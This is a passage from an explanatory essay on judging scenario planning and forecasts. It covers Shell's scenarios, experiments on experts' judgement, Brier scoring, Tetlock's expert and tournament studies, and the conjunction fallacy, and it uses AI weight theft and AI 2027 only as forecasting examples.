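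Andersson's criticism would apply even if every scenario had been accurate. She argues that Shell used scenarios mainly to influence people. In her account, they helped persuade managers, governments and the public that large oil companies still had a valuable role, at a time when producing countries were taking control of their oil and environmentalists were talking about limits to growth. They also helped Shell think about how to exploit disagreements among the producers. If she is right, Shell could have judged its scenarios by whether governments left it alone, and a scenario that passed that test might still have misled everyone else.

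We can't tell from Shell's results how much its scenarios helped, because nobody can rerun the 1970s without them. General Electric was also an early user, and Fosbrook notes that it lost a lot of market share in the 1980s, but we can learn about as little from that as from Shell's success. Comparing many companies would be better. The study that tried this found that companies using scenarios grew faster and were more profitable, but Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, point out that successful companies may simply have more time and money for scenario planning.

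### Experiments on judgement

Phadnis and colleagues argue that we can't judge scenario planning by how decisions turn out, because too many other things affect the outcome, so they studied whether scenarios change what experts think. Their argument holds for a single decision. With enough companies, assigned at random to use scenarios or not, the other influences would tend to average out, but few companies would agree to take part and wait twenty years for the result.

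The researchers ran three one-day workshops on American freight transport, at a state transport department, a port and a federal agency. Participants included transport executives and government planners, and the agencies intended to use their advice. A few days before each workshop, each expert said which investments the agency should make over the next thirty years and how confident they were. The researchers then assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, randomizing within each type of employer. The experts studied their scenario in a group, rated the investments for it, and answered the original questions again. In the afternoon they heard about all the scenarios and answered the questions a third time.

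Overall, the experts were about as confident after seeing several scenarios as they were before. At the port, average confidence was 81.1% before and 81.4% after, even though 198 of the 285 individual judgements had changed. At the state transport department, 46% of answers were "highly certain" both times, while the share in favour of investing fell from 80% to 73%.

After the morning session, experts had tended to move in the direction of the scenario they had studied. The port results were:

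| How the group rated the investment for its scenario | Changed judgements | Moved in the matching direction | Share of all changed judgements moving that way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 62 | 39 became more favourable (63%) | 47% |
| Wasteful | 70 | 48 became less favourable (69%) | 53% |

This isn't obviously an improvement. The question was about the next thirty years in general, but the experts received their scenarios at random. Someone given a future with busy ports could come to like port investments more without learning anything about how likely that future was. The ratings also came from the same people whose opinions the researchers were measuring, which would produce some agreement anyway. People who started out certain changed fewer of their judgements, 37% at the port compared with 71% for everyone.

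At the federal agency, the researchers asked experts to choose among four strategies of varying flexibility for each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings. The strategies ranged from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for later. The share choosing the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50%, and the share choosing the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%. Advocates of scenarios would hope for this shift, because a flexible plan leaves room for several futures. But all 351 pairs of answers came from 27 people, and the statistical test treated the pairs as independent, so the result is less certain than it looks. The questionnaire also stated how flexible each option was, and people may have guessed which answer the organisers would like.

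None of the three workshops had a control group, because the agencies wanted everybody's advice. Some experts would probably have changed their answers after a day of discussion without scenarios, or just because they were filling in the form again.

Phadnis and colleagues found only three earlier experiments, all with students, and two of them had opposite results on confidence. In a 1993 experiment by Paul Schoemaker, business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after using scenarios. In a 1996 experiment by Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek, psychology students who read scenarios were more confident than a control group in their forecasts of things like world population. We can tell whether either change is an improvement only by comparing the forecasts with what happens. Wider ranges, for example, are better if the old ones missed the truth too often, but otherwise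 they are just less informative.

The third experiment, Meissner and Wulf's *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently, for example as lives saved instead of lives lost. Scenario planning reduced this bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. The framing result is probably the best evidence here that scenarios can improve judgement, since a choice shouldn't depend on the wording. The result on quality is weaker because, as Phadnis and colleagues point out, the students rated their own decisions. People may well rate a decision more highly when they have just put a lot of work into it.

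*How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, a later MIT Sloan Management Review article on the freight workshops, describes how a scenario convinced managers at the delivery company UPS to invest in retail locations. It still calls the evidence that scenarios affect executives' judgement "almost nonexistent". The experiments suggest that scenarios change people's minds, and may make them less sensitive to wording and more interested in flexible plans. The experiments don't show that people who use scenarios gain a more accurate view of the future.

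### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred "very likely" technical innovations is easier to check because it consists of forecasts with a deadline. Muehlhauser describes Richard Albright's 2002 assessment of the list, in which eight experts independently rated each item from 1 to 5. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good one that had come true, a 3 something that hadn't happened yet, a 4 a plain mistake, and a 5 ("What?") a prediction that left the judge wondering what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted an item as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the hundred passed.

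The four best-rated items were cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts directly to homes, and a range of uses for lasers. The four worst were human hibernation for months or years, human hibernation for hours or days, the use of nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining, and cheap ground-based missile defence. Computing and communications appear in the top four but not the bottom four, though eight items are too few to estimate a hit rate for each field.

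The judges often disagreed, especially about vague items. It's fairly clear whether satellites broadcast to homes, but Kahn and Wiener also predicted "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", and a generous judge could count almost any new exercise class. In the item on lasers, they named eight uses, including welding, illumination and power transmission, without saying how many had to happen.

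The scoring method also had problems. If five judges gave an item a 2 and three gave it a 3, the average was about 2.4 and the item failed, although most of the judges thought it had come true. If four gave it a 1 and four gave it a 3, the average was exactly 2 and the item passed, although half of them thought it hadn't happened. The scale also mixed up how accurate a prediction was with how impressive it was. The 45% figure is therefore approximate, but only a very large error would make the list look good.

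That is because Kahn and Wiener had been so confident. They said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, and they called a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser takes this to mean probabilities between about 17% and 83% (odds of 1 to 5 and 5 to 1). Each of the hundred innovations on the main list should then have had more than an 83% chance, and at least 83 or so should have come true. He finds them overconfident even if "very likely" meant something like 65 to 90%. For comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a fairly hard general knowledge question are right about 70 to 80% of the time.

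Muehlhauser is more cautious about calling 45% a poor result in itself. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same hundred items, so we don't know whether Kahn and Wiener did better or worse than their contemporaries would have. Some of the items may have been obvious at the time and others very daring.

The score doesn't apply to the Standard World and its variations, which Kahn and Wiener didn't claim were probable. Muehlhauser suggests asking instead whether the real world of 2000 looked roughly like any of them. If it did, that would be some evidence for the method. If it was radically different from all of them, we might doubt that the scenarios had been much use to planners. He didn't carry out this check, and anyone who does will have to decide, preferably beforehand, how close the resemblance must be.

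### Could a scenario exercise fail?

Critics can object that no outcome counts against scenario planning, because planners can claim foresight when events match a scenario and say they weren't predicting anything when events don't. Wilkinson and Kupers, both former Shell planners, wrote in the Harvard Business Review (2013) that Shell's method "has never really been about predicting the future". That position is reasonable on its own. A school fire drill can be useful in a year without a fire, and it makes no sense to judge the drill by its accuracy.

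A school can time a fire drill and find that half the pupils went to the wrong exit. Scenario planners can defend their stories as drills only if they also say what the exercise should achieve and then check whether it did. They also have to stop taking credit when a story happens to come true. Shell's head of scenarios was claiming foresight when he said that scenarios had shown the company its oil price problems in advance. Anyone who accepts that as evidence for the method should also accept the $6.15 ceiling and the missed warnings about Iran as evidence against it.

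Defenders of scenario planning can also blame its failures on the people using it. The consultancy McKinsey says that scenario planning "often underdelivers", and that the reason can be a lack of experience. That may well be true, and failures by beginners don't show that the method is flawed. The explanation can be tested if someone specifies how much experience is enough. Shell's senior planners had been writing scenarios for most of a decade when the Iranian revolution surprised them, so inexperience can't explain every failure.

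Wack's team once applied a test that the exercise could fail. It checked whether Shell's decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios and found that most were not. The planners concluded that the exercise hadn't worked and changed how they did it, rather than claiming that it had opened managers' minds in some way that didn't show.

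## What does scoring a forecast require, and why did Philip Tetlock demand it?

A security analyst might write that China could well steal the weights of a leading American AI model before long. If no theft comes to light by 2030, she can say she only wrote "could", and if one does, she can say she saw it coming. No outcome would show that she was wrong, so nobody can use the outcome to assess her judgement.

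To turn her claim into a forecast that someone can score, she has to supply four things:

- A defined event. An outsider copies the complete weights of a model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google sells access to.
- A deadline, such as 31 December 2029.
- A probability, such as 40%. Words won't do, because "might happen" can mean anything from a 10% to a 90% chance, as Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out.
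- A resolution rule, which says who decides and on what evidence. The answer might be yes if the company or the American government publicly confirms the theft by the deadline.

Under the resolution rule, a theft that stays secret counts as no theft, so she is forecasting whether a theft will happen and become public in time. If she thinks there is a 40% chance of a theft, and a 50% chance that a theft would become public in time, she should forecast 20%.

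Forecasting researchers check their wording with the "clairvoyance test". A question passes if someone who could see the whole future could answer it without asking what it means. Writing such a question is hard. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would officially declare that they had nuclear weapons, with at least one verifiable test explosion as evidence. India had exploded a device in 1974 without declaring itself a nuclear power, so people could argue about when it became one. The researchers counted India from its 1998 tests, then rescored the forecasts as if it had qualified by 1993, and the five-year scores didn't change.

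### The Brier score

The usual way to score probabilities comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who published it in 1950. Write *f* for the stated probability and *x* for the outcome, with *x* = 1 if the event happened and *x* = 0 if it didn't. The score for one forecast is (*f* − *x*)², and the score for a set of *N* forecasts is the average:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*f* − *x*)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Here are five invented forecasts:

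| Event | Stated probability | Did it happen? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| B | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| C | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| D | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| E | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |

The squared gaps add up to 1.31, so the Brier score is 0.262, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time. Event E accounts for most of the total, because squaring penalizes a confident miss heavily. If E hadn't happened, the score would have been 0.102, so five forecasts are far too few to judge anybody by.

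A forecaster can lose points in two ways. One is poor *calibration*, where the stated probabilities don't match how often the events happen. The other is poor *discrimination*, where the forecaster gives much the same probability to events that happen and events that don't. Take a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, and three forecasters:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
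|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 60% on 40 days, of which 24 are wet; 10% on the other 60, of which 6 are wet | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Carla | 90% on the same 40 days; 0% on the other 60 | 0.042 | 0.06 | 0.192 |

Anna is perfectly calibrated, but she is no help to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Ben is also perfectly calibrated and can tell wetter days from drier ones. Carla can tell them apart just as well, but she is overconfident. The figures fit together as follows:

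Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − discrimination

The calibration error is the average squared gap between each probability the forecaster gave and how often it rained when they gave it. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall frequency of rain. The uncertainty term depends only on the weather, so here it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for every forecaster.

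### Why the formula squares the gap

Scoring people by the plain gap between *f* and *x* would reward them for claiming certainty they don't have. Suppose someone believes an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, she expects an average gap of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she says 100%, she expects an average gap of only 0.3.

Under the Brier score, someone who believes the probability is *p* and states *f* expects a score of

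*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

She can't change the second term on the right, and the first is smallest when *f* = *p*. In the example she expects 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%, so she does best to report what she believes. A formula that rewards this is called a *proper scoring rule*. Another is the logarithmic score, which gives a score of −ln(*f*) if the event happens and −ln(1 − *f*) if it doesn't. It treats moderate errors much as the Brier score does, but gives an infinitely bad score to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that happens.

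A proper scoring rule gives forecasters no reason to misreport their probabilities to improve their expected score, but they may have other reasons to do so. An official who expects to lose her job for missing an attack, but not for raising a false alarm, may overstate the risk however her forecasts are scored.

### Two decades of expert forecasts

Tetlock wanted to know how political experts would do if someone scored their predictions. According to *Forecasting Tournaments*, he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Some accounts mention more than 80,000 forecasts, probably because they count each probability separately. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, which introduced a debate about the book's findings, describes the participants as economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists.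 Tetlock had to promise them anonymity.

A typical question offered three outcomes. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* gives the example of whether an economy would grow by less than 1.75%, by between 1.75% and 3.25%, or by more. The experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10. The study ran for almost twenty years so that Tetlock could see which outcomes occurred.

He compared the experts with simple prediction rules. One gave every outcome the same probability. Others predicted that events would happen as often as they had in the past, or that the latest trend would continue. Cato Unbound reports that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reads the book's main chart as showing that many experts did worse than chance and that simple algorithms beat all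 of them.

Someone who has studied a country for years can still do worse than chance if she is overconfident. Suppose an expert always gives 80% to one outcome and 10% to each of the other two, and her favourite comes true 45% of the time. She knows something, since a blind guess would be right only a third of the time. Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for all three outcomes, so she scores 0.06 when she is right and 1.46 when she is wrong, or about 0.83 on average. Someone who gives a third to each outcome always scores 0.67, which is better.

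In their long-range study, Tetlock and colleagues say that experts did better than chimpanzees throwing darts, although many readers had concluded otherwise. They say the experts struggled to beat people from other fields, and had trouble beating past frequencies on things like changes of leader and economic indicators. The study also didn't show what experts could do at their best, because it had no public winners and the experts had little reason to try hard.

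Tetlock found that experts' style of thinking helped explain why some forecast better than others. He used a questionnaire to sort them into "hedgehogs", who know one big thing, and "foxes", who know many small things. A hedgehog explains most events with a single theory, is impatient with people who don't see it, and is confident about forecasting. A fox combines ideas from several sources and doubts that politics is very predictable. Foxes scored better. Experts with a strong need for settled answers, which hedgehogs tend to have, were especially likely to overrate their long-range forecasts in their own specialities.

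Caution could explain part of the foxes' advantage, since the Brier score penalizes confident misses heavily. But in the chart Kokotajlo describes, experts closer to the fox end did better overall on calibration and discrimination, and caution alone can't improve discrimination. Because the experts weren't assigned to be foxes or hedgehogs, we still can't tell from the study whether a hedgehog would improve by thinking more like a fox.

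### What experts said when they were wrong

Tetlock also recorded how experts explained their misses. The table applies their main defences to an invented expert who, in 1992, gave an 80% chance that Quebec would leave Canada by 1997.

| Defence | How the expert might put it |
|---|---|
| The conditions didn't hold | I was assuming that the federal government would refuse to compromise. |
| An outside shock | Something nobody could have foreseen changed the voters' minds. |
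| It almost happened | The separatists lost the 1995 referendum by about one percentage point. |
| Just off on timing | Quebec will leave, but later than I thought. |
| Politics is unpredictable | Nobody can forecast this sort of thing. |
| The right mistake to make | It was better to exaggerate the danger than to ignore it. |
| Bad luck | I gave a 20% chance to Quebec staying, and it stayed. |

Any of these could be true, but Tetlock complained that experts used them to avoid changing their minds. According to CXO Advisory, an investment research site that summarises the book, he tested this by comparing how far the experts revised their beliefs after new evidence with how far Bayes' rule required them to.

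Suppose the expert on Quebec is 80% sure of her theory of nationalism. If the theory is right, Quebec has a 90% chance of leaving by 1997, and if a rival theory is right, 30%. Before the event, she should forecast 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%. CXO Advisory reports that experts generally forecast as though their own view were certain to be right, which here would mean saying 90%. When Quebec stays, her confidence in the theory should fall to

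(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 36%.

A defence lets her stay at 80%. Tetlock found that experts who had been wrong tended to revise their beliefs too little. *Forecasting Tournaments* adds that experts with a strong need for settled answers were especially reluctant to admit mistakes.

Experts who use vague language don't need the defences, because they have made no definite claim to explain away. An advocate can say that if the government follows a certain path, then, all else being equal, some outcome might occur. All else is never equal, and "might" covers almost any probability. A story about the future has the same problem if its author doesn't say which parts have to come true. Tetlock and colleagues thought vagueness let rival theories of human nature survive for decades in policy debates, however badly their predictions turned out. Tetlock demanded numbers and deadlines so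 that events could count against one side of a debate.

### When a defence is fair

A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance can reasonably blame bad luck if it doesn't happen. But if five independent events each have an 80% chance, all five will fail to happen only about one time in 3,000. Scoring many forecasts is a way to find out whether a forecaster has been unlucky.

The defence that a forecast was "just off on timing" can be fair to the theory behind it, even though the dated forecast was wrong. An engineer who says that a bridge will fall within five years has understood something important if it falls in the sixth. But if her new forecast has no deadline, she can wait forever. She can make the defence respectable by saying what she now expects, by when, and how much confidence she will lose if it doesn't happen.

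Researchers can test the defence that a predicted event "almost happened" by changing the outcomes and rescoring the forecasts. In the long-range study, Tetlock and colleagues asked which alternative outcomes had been at least moderately plausible, then rescored the forecasts as if those had occurred. When they treated Iran as having acquired nuclear weapons, the specialists' advantage over other forecasters grew slightly. When they treated Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan as having seceded, one at a time, specialists and non-specialists on borders still did about equally well. Anyone who uses this defence should also apply it to their correct forecasts, because some of those outcomes almost didn't happen.

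The "right mistake" defence confuses how likely an event is with how seriously to prepare for it. Someone may sensibly prepare for a 10% risk of war as seriously as another person would for a 50% risk, because missing a war is much worse than a false alarm, but the probability is still 10%. Tetlock tried adjusting the scores to allow for such defences, and Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that the hedgehogs still did worse.

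For disputes between schools of thought, Tetlock and colleagues propose scorecards inspired by the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Reviewers would mark each side on how strongly it resists unwelcome results and on whether its excuses lead to new predictions that could fail. Tetlock and colleagues apply this to their own side as well. Specialists did no better than others on questions about borders, and time pressure is a weak excuse because the nuclear specialists were also hurried and still did better than non-specialists. A more promising excuse is that scientists understand bomb-building better than secession, provided someone then predicts how much accuracy will improve where the science is stronger.

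### The intelligence tournament

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament between five research teams. The teams gave probabilities for hundreds of questions and updated them as news came in. A typical question, in Kokotajlo's account, was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Most questions were about events between a month and a year ahead. IARPA chose questions with sensible answers between 10% and 90%, because questions about nearly impossible or nearly certain events do little to separate good forecasters from bad ones.

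Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of online volunteers. Its Brier score was 60% lower than the official control group's in the first year and 78% lower in the second. It beat competing university teams by 30% to 70%. It also did 25% or 30% better than a prediction market in which intelligence analysts with access to classified information traded on the answers. The winners reported most of these margins themselves, but IARPA controlled the data and the scoring and made the data public.

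The project assigned volunteers at random to different conditions to find out what helped. *Forecasting Tournaments* gives these rough contributions:

- Recruiting and keeping better forecasters improved accuracy by about 10%.
- Training improved it by about 10%. It took about an hour, and in the first year some volunteers learned about probability and others about using scenarios.
- Working in teams or prediction markets improved it by about 10% over working alone.
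- Better ways of combining the forecasts added about 35% over a simple average.

The best method of combining forecasts weighted some forecasts more heavily than others, then moved the average away from 50%. If twenty people each say 70% based on different evidence, the group knows more than any one of them, so its forecast should be higher than 70%.

Every year the project put its top 2% of forecasters, the "superforecasters", into separate teams. Some experts predicted that they had just been lucky and would soon do worse. Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, far more than luck would produce. The best individual in the second year had a Brier score of 0.14 on the tournament's scale of 0 to 2. Spreading the probability evenly would have given 0.53, while someone who is 93% confident about every yes-or-no question and right 93%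 of the time gets about 0.13. Over the whole tournament, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

The tournament's results are more hopeful than the earlier study's, because they show that some people forecast well year after year and that training and teamwork help. But nearly all of this evidence comes from forecasts about politics and economics less than a year ahead. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, noted in 2019 that it provided no direct evidence about how predictable advanced AI was. He still thought people forecasting AI should copy the winners' habits, because those who did well on one kind of political question usually did well on others.

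### Looking 25 years ahead

Forecasts get worse as the date gets further away, and some sceptics think they become worthless after a few years. Tetlock's long-range study is one of the few tests of this, because few researchers wrote down precise forecasts decades ago. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked people to estimate the chances that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about secessions and border changes. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

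On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057. The specialists' score worsened from about 0.02 at five years to about 0.05 at 25, but that was still better than the 0.12 or so they would have got at 25 years by predicting that no country would change. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, and errors grew two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons. By 25 years both groups scored about 0.15, not much better than the 0.17 that someone could have got by knowing in advance how many borders would change but not which ones.

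This is weak evidence that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. Only 13 people took part in 1988, four of them nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, so the specialists' success depends heavily on three countries. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and they concede that this biased the test in the forecasters' favor. A forecast about AI research that speeds itself up doesn't have that advantage.

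### Rare disasters

A tournament can also reward people for accurate answers to unimportant questions. For example, a question about whether a naval clash will kill one sailor is easy to resolve within a year, but a war between China and the United States would matter far more. Fred Iklé made a similar point in the 1960s, when he said that true predictions may be trivial.

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, pressed this objection with several co-authors in 2022, calling superforecasting a "masquerade". They were concerned about events that have *fat-tailed* distributions, where a few extreme cases account for most of the harm. Most wars kill relatively few people, for example, but one world war can kill more than hundreds of small ones. A forecaster could be right about nearly every small war, miss the world war, and still have an excellent Brier score.

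The arithmetic supports them on this point. If a disaster has a 1% chance, someone who says 1% expects a Brier score of 0.0099, and someone who says 0% expects 0.0100. Detecting that difference would take a vast number of forecasts, yet a government that believes the second person will make no preparations. A logarithmic score would give the 0% forecast an infinite penalty if the disaster happened, but most of the time it doesn't happen, so there is still very little to score.

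Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments were meant to help analysts answer questions that would soon have answers, not to measure the risk of extreme events. They add that a small naval clash may be an early warning of something worse. They also argue that Taleb can't avoid probabilities. He and his co-authors accept that some claims of catastrophic risk are frivolous, and rejecting those claims requires judging them too unlikely. Without that judgment, anyone with a frightening story could stop any new technology.

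Governments can't prepare for every imaginable disaster, so they need some idea of which are more likely. But Tetlock, Lu and Mellers admit that their methods may help less and less as events become rarer, and that nobody had tested how well superforecasters cope with extreme risks. In their illustration, loosely based on tournament results, superforecasters who want to catch half of the events that will happen have to accept false alarms for 16% of those that won't, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. To catch 99%, they have to accept false alarms for 90%, compared with 96%. Better forecasters therefore help much less when someone can't risk missing any of the events.

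In the long-range study, one event could have reversed which group scored better. In 1997, nuclear specialists gave an average 5% chance to the use of nuclear weapons in combat within ten years, and non-specialists gave 13%. No such attack happened by 2022, and over the 10- and 25-year questions the specialists scored 0.01 and the others 0.06, where lower is better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. For the hundred years to 2097, the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%, and nobody can score those forecasts until then unless a nuclear war comes first.

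## Does a detailed story make a future seem more likely than it is?

Two events together can never be more probable than either one alone, so the details of the theft in *AI 2027* can't make the story more likely. This rule, called the conjunction rule, holds even if one event would explain the other very well. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested whether professional forecasters follow it.

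### The forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. Everyone chose from the same nine answers, ranging from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

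The forecasters answered another pair of questions about oil, and 245 Canadian students answered a similar pair about a flood. The table gives geometric means, which a few very high answers affect less than they affect ordinary averages.

| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Break in US–Soviet relations: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and a break in relations: 0.47% |
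| Forecasters | 30% drop in American oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and a 30% drop in consumption: 0.36% |
| Students | Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | California earthquake that causes a flood in which over 1,000 people drown: 3.1% |

In every row the more detailed event got the higher estimate. For Poland it was more than three times as high.

Different people answered each version, so no individual forecaster contradicted himself. If an invasion was a likely route to a break in relations and the group that didn't read about Poland hadn't thought of it, the longer question contained a useful reminder and the 0.14% estimate was too low. The experiment can't rule this out, since nobody knows the right probability. But Poland had been under martial law since December 1981, so it would be surprising if many professional analysts had never considered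 an invasion. And if they needed a reminder, their estimates still depended on which story somebody happened to mention.

People also break the rule when they see both versions side by side. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey of adult men, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. 58% chose the second answer, which is wrong. When the researchers made the man over 55 a different person, Mr G., only 29% of another group made the corresponding mistake. The connection between age and heart attacks had apparently led more people to choose the combined statement.

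Motives have a similar effect. In another problem, students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman by how likely they were. When one possible finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it above the finding that he was a drug addict. When it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to make an act seem more likely if it explains the act reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself and isn't the first thing that comes to mind. A well-researched scenario contains many details like this.

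Tversky and Kahneman think people answer an easier question and then don't adjust enough. Suppose an invasion of Poland had a 1% chance, and relations would break down in 40% of the cases where it happened. The chance of both is 0.4%. But it's natural to picture the invasion first and then ask how Washington would respond, which brings the 40% to mind. Someone who adjusts down from 40% may still end up far above 0.4%.

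The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has objected that many such biases, including this one, disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins has some sympathy for this approach in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, but doesn't think it overturns the original findings. Asking about frequencies also doesn't always remove the bias. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of the men in the health survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage had had heart attacks and were over 55, 65% gave the higher figure for the second question. Someone estimating the chance of an invasion also has no group of a hundred similar years to count.

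### When the parts add up to more than the whole

Several stories can cause trouble together even if no single estimate looks unreasonable. Take a family with a morning flight to catch. Asked for the chance that they will miss it, they say 10%. Then somebody asks about the possible causes one at a time, counting only the main cause so that the cases don't overlap:

| Main cause of missing the flight | Estimate |
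|---|---|
| Somebody oversleeps | 4% |
| Traffic | 5% |
| The security queue | 4% |
| A forgotten passport | 2% |
| Anything else | 3% |
| **Total** | **18%** |

The probabilities should add up to 10%, since these are all the ways of missing the flight. Psychologists call splitting a possibility into parts *unpacking*, and people often give the parts a higher total probability than they gave the whole.

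This alone doesn't show which number is wrong. The family may have forgotten about passports when they said 10%, in which case 18% is the better estimate. Or each danger may have seemed bigger than it was while they were thinking about it. They can learn more by also unpacking the ways of *catching* the flight, such as arriving early, arriving late but finding no queue, or being saved by a delay. If these add up to 95%, the total is 113%, so some of the estimates must be too high, even if the exercise produced useful reminders.

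### Tetlock's scenario experiments

Tetlock ran a test of this kind on his political experts, described in chapter 7 of *Expert Political Judgment*. Scenario consultants say that imagining a wider range of futures makes people less overconfident. According to the economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2006), Tetlock had experts work through many possible scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Beforehand, their probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards they rated every outcome as more likely, and for Canada the average expert's probabilities added up to 158%.

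Tetlock's explanation was that experts started with a vague idea, such as Canada disintegrating, and then explored more and more specific versions of it, such as one in which Quebec leaves, the Maritime provinces try to stay with Ontario, and Alberta considers joining the United States. In stories like these, "the images are vivid, the plotlines plausible", and it takes effort to remember everything else that could happen.

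An expert could make the numbers add up again by dividing them all by 1.58. But this wouldn't undo the damage if the exercise had raised the dramatic outcomes more than the dull one. Here is an invented expert:

| Outcome | Before | After | After, scaled back to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 70% | 79% | 50% |
| Quebec leaves and the rest stays together | 20% | 47% | 30% |
| Quebec leaves and the rest breaks up | 10% | 32% | 20% |
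| **Total** | **100%** | **158%** | **100%** |

Canada stayed together, so this expert's score on Brier's original formula would have worsened from 0.14 before the exercise to 0.38 after it, even with the total corrected.

According to Caplan, Tetlock's real experts also became less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. This is weaker evidence than the 158% total, which is a mistake whatever happens to Canada. An exercise that makes people expect more upheaval will make their forecasts less accurate when things stay calm and may make them more accurate when things change, and Tetlock tested it on only two topics.

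Open-minded foxes working in their own specialities were the most affected, although foxes were generally the better forecasters. Caplan argues that hedgehogs scoffed at odd hypotheticals and so kept their old estimates, while foxes took the hypotheticals seriously. Specialist knowledge probably made this worse. Someone who knows Albertan politics can think of more reasons than an outsider why Alberta might turn towards the United States, and each reason makes the story easier to believe.

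Kokotajlo noticed the same mistake in himself in 2019, six years before he and his co-authors published *AI 2027*. He was answering questions on the forecasting site Metaculus about the probability of human extinction from various causes, and realised that his answers were going to add up to more than 100%. He had to lower them all to leave room for the last few disasters on the list. He wrote that he wouldn't have noticed without explicit numbers, and that if he had considered only a few of the causes, he would have thought them too likely.

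### What stories are good for

Stories can still be useful to a forecaster. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set limits on a probability. They objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

A list of questions covers only what its author thought to ask. A government that asks forecasters how many refugees will arrive by December may get an excellent estimate and still not notice that the refugees will need school places in September. Someone who writes out what happens to one family after it crosses the border will eventually have to consider school. Wicke et al. (2019) make a related case for scenarios in *Using scenarios to forecast outcomes of a refugee crisis*. Host countries have to arrange shelter, food, water, sanitation and health services, and scenarios can describe the best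 and worst outcomes in several of these areas.

An Oxford University Press blog article (2016) defends scenarios on similar grounds, using an exercise in Geneva whose financial crisis scenario anticipated a real one. The article says the exercise mattered because it showed how "hemmed in" people's thinking about the future can be, not because the prediction was successful.

Stories can also reduce overconfidence. Kokotajlo reports Tetlock's view that accounts of how the past could have gone differently help people remember how uncertain they once were. For example, a forecaster who thinks Canada was bound to survive could write a history in which Quebec's separatists won the 1995 referendum. Kokotajlo also says superforecasters commonly appoint a "red team" to argue against whatever the group believes.

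### Scenario training against probability training

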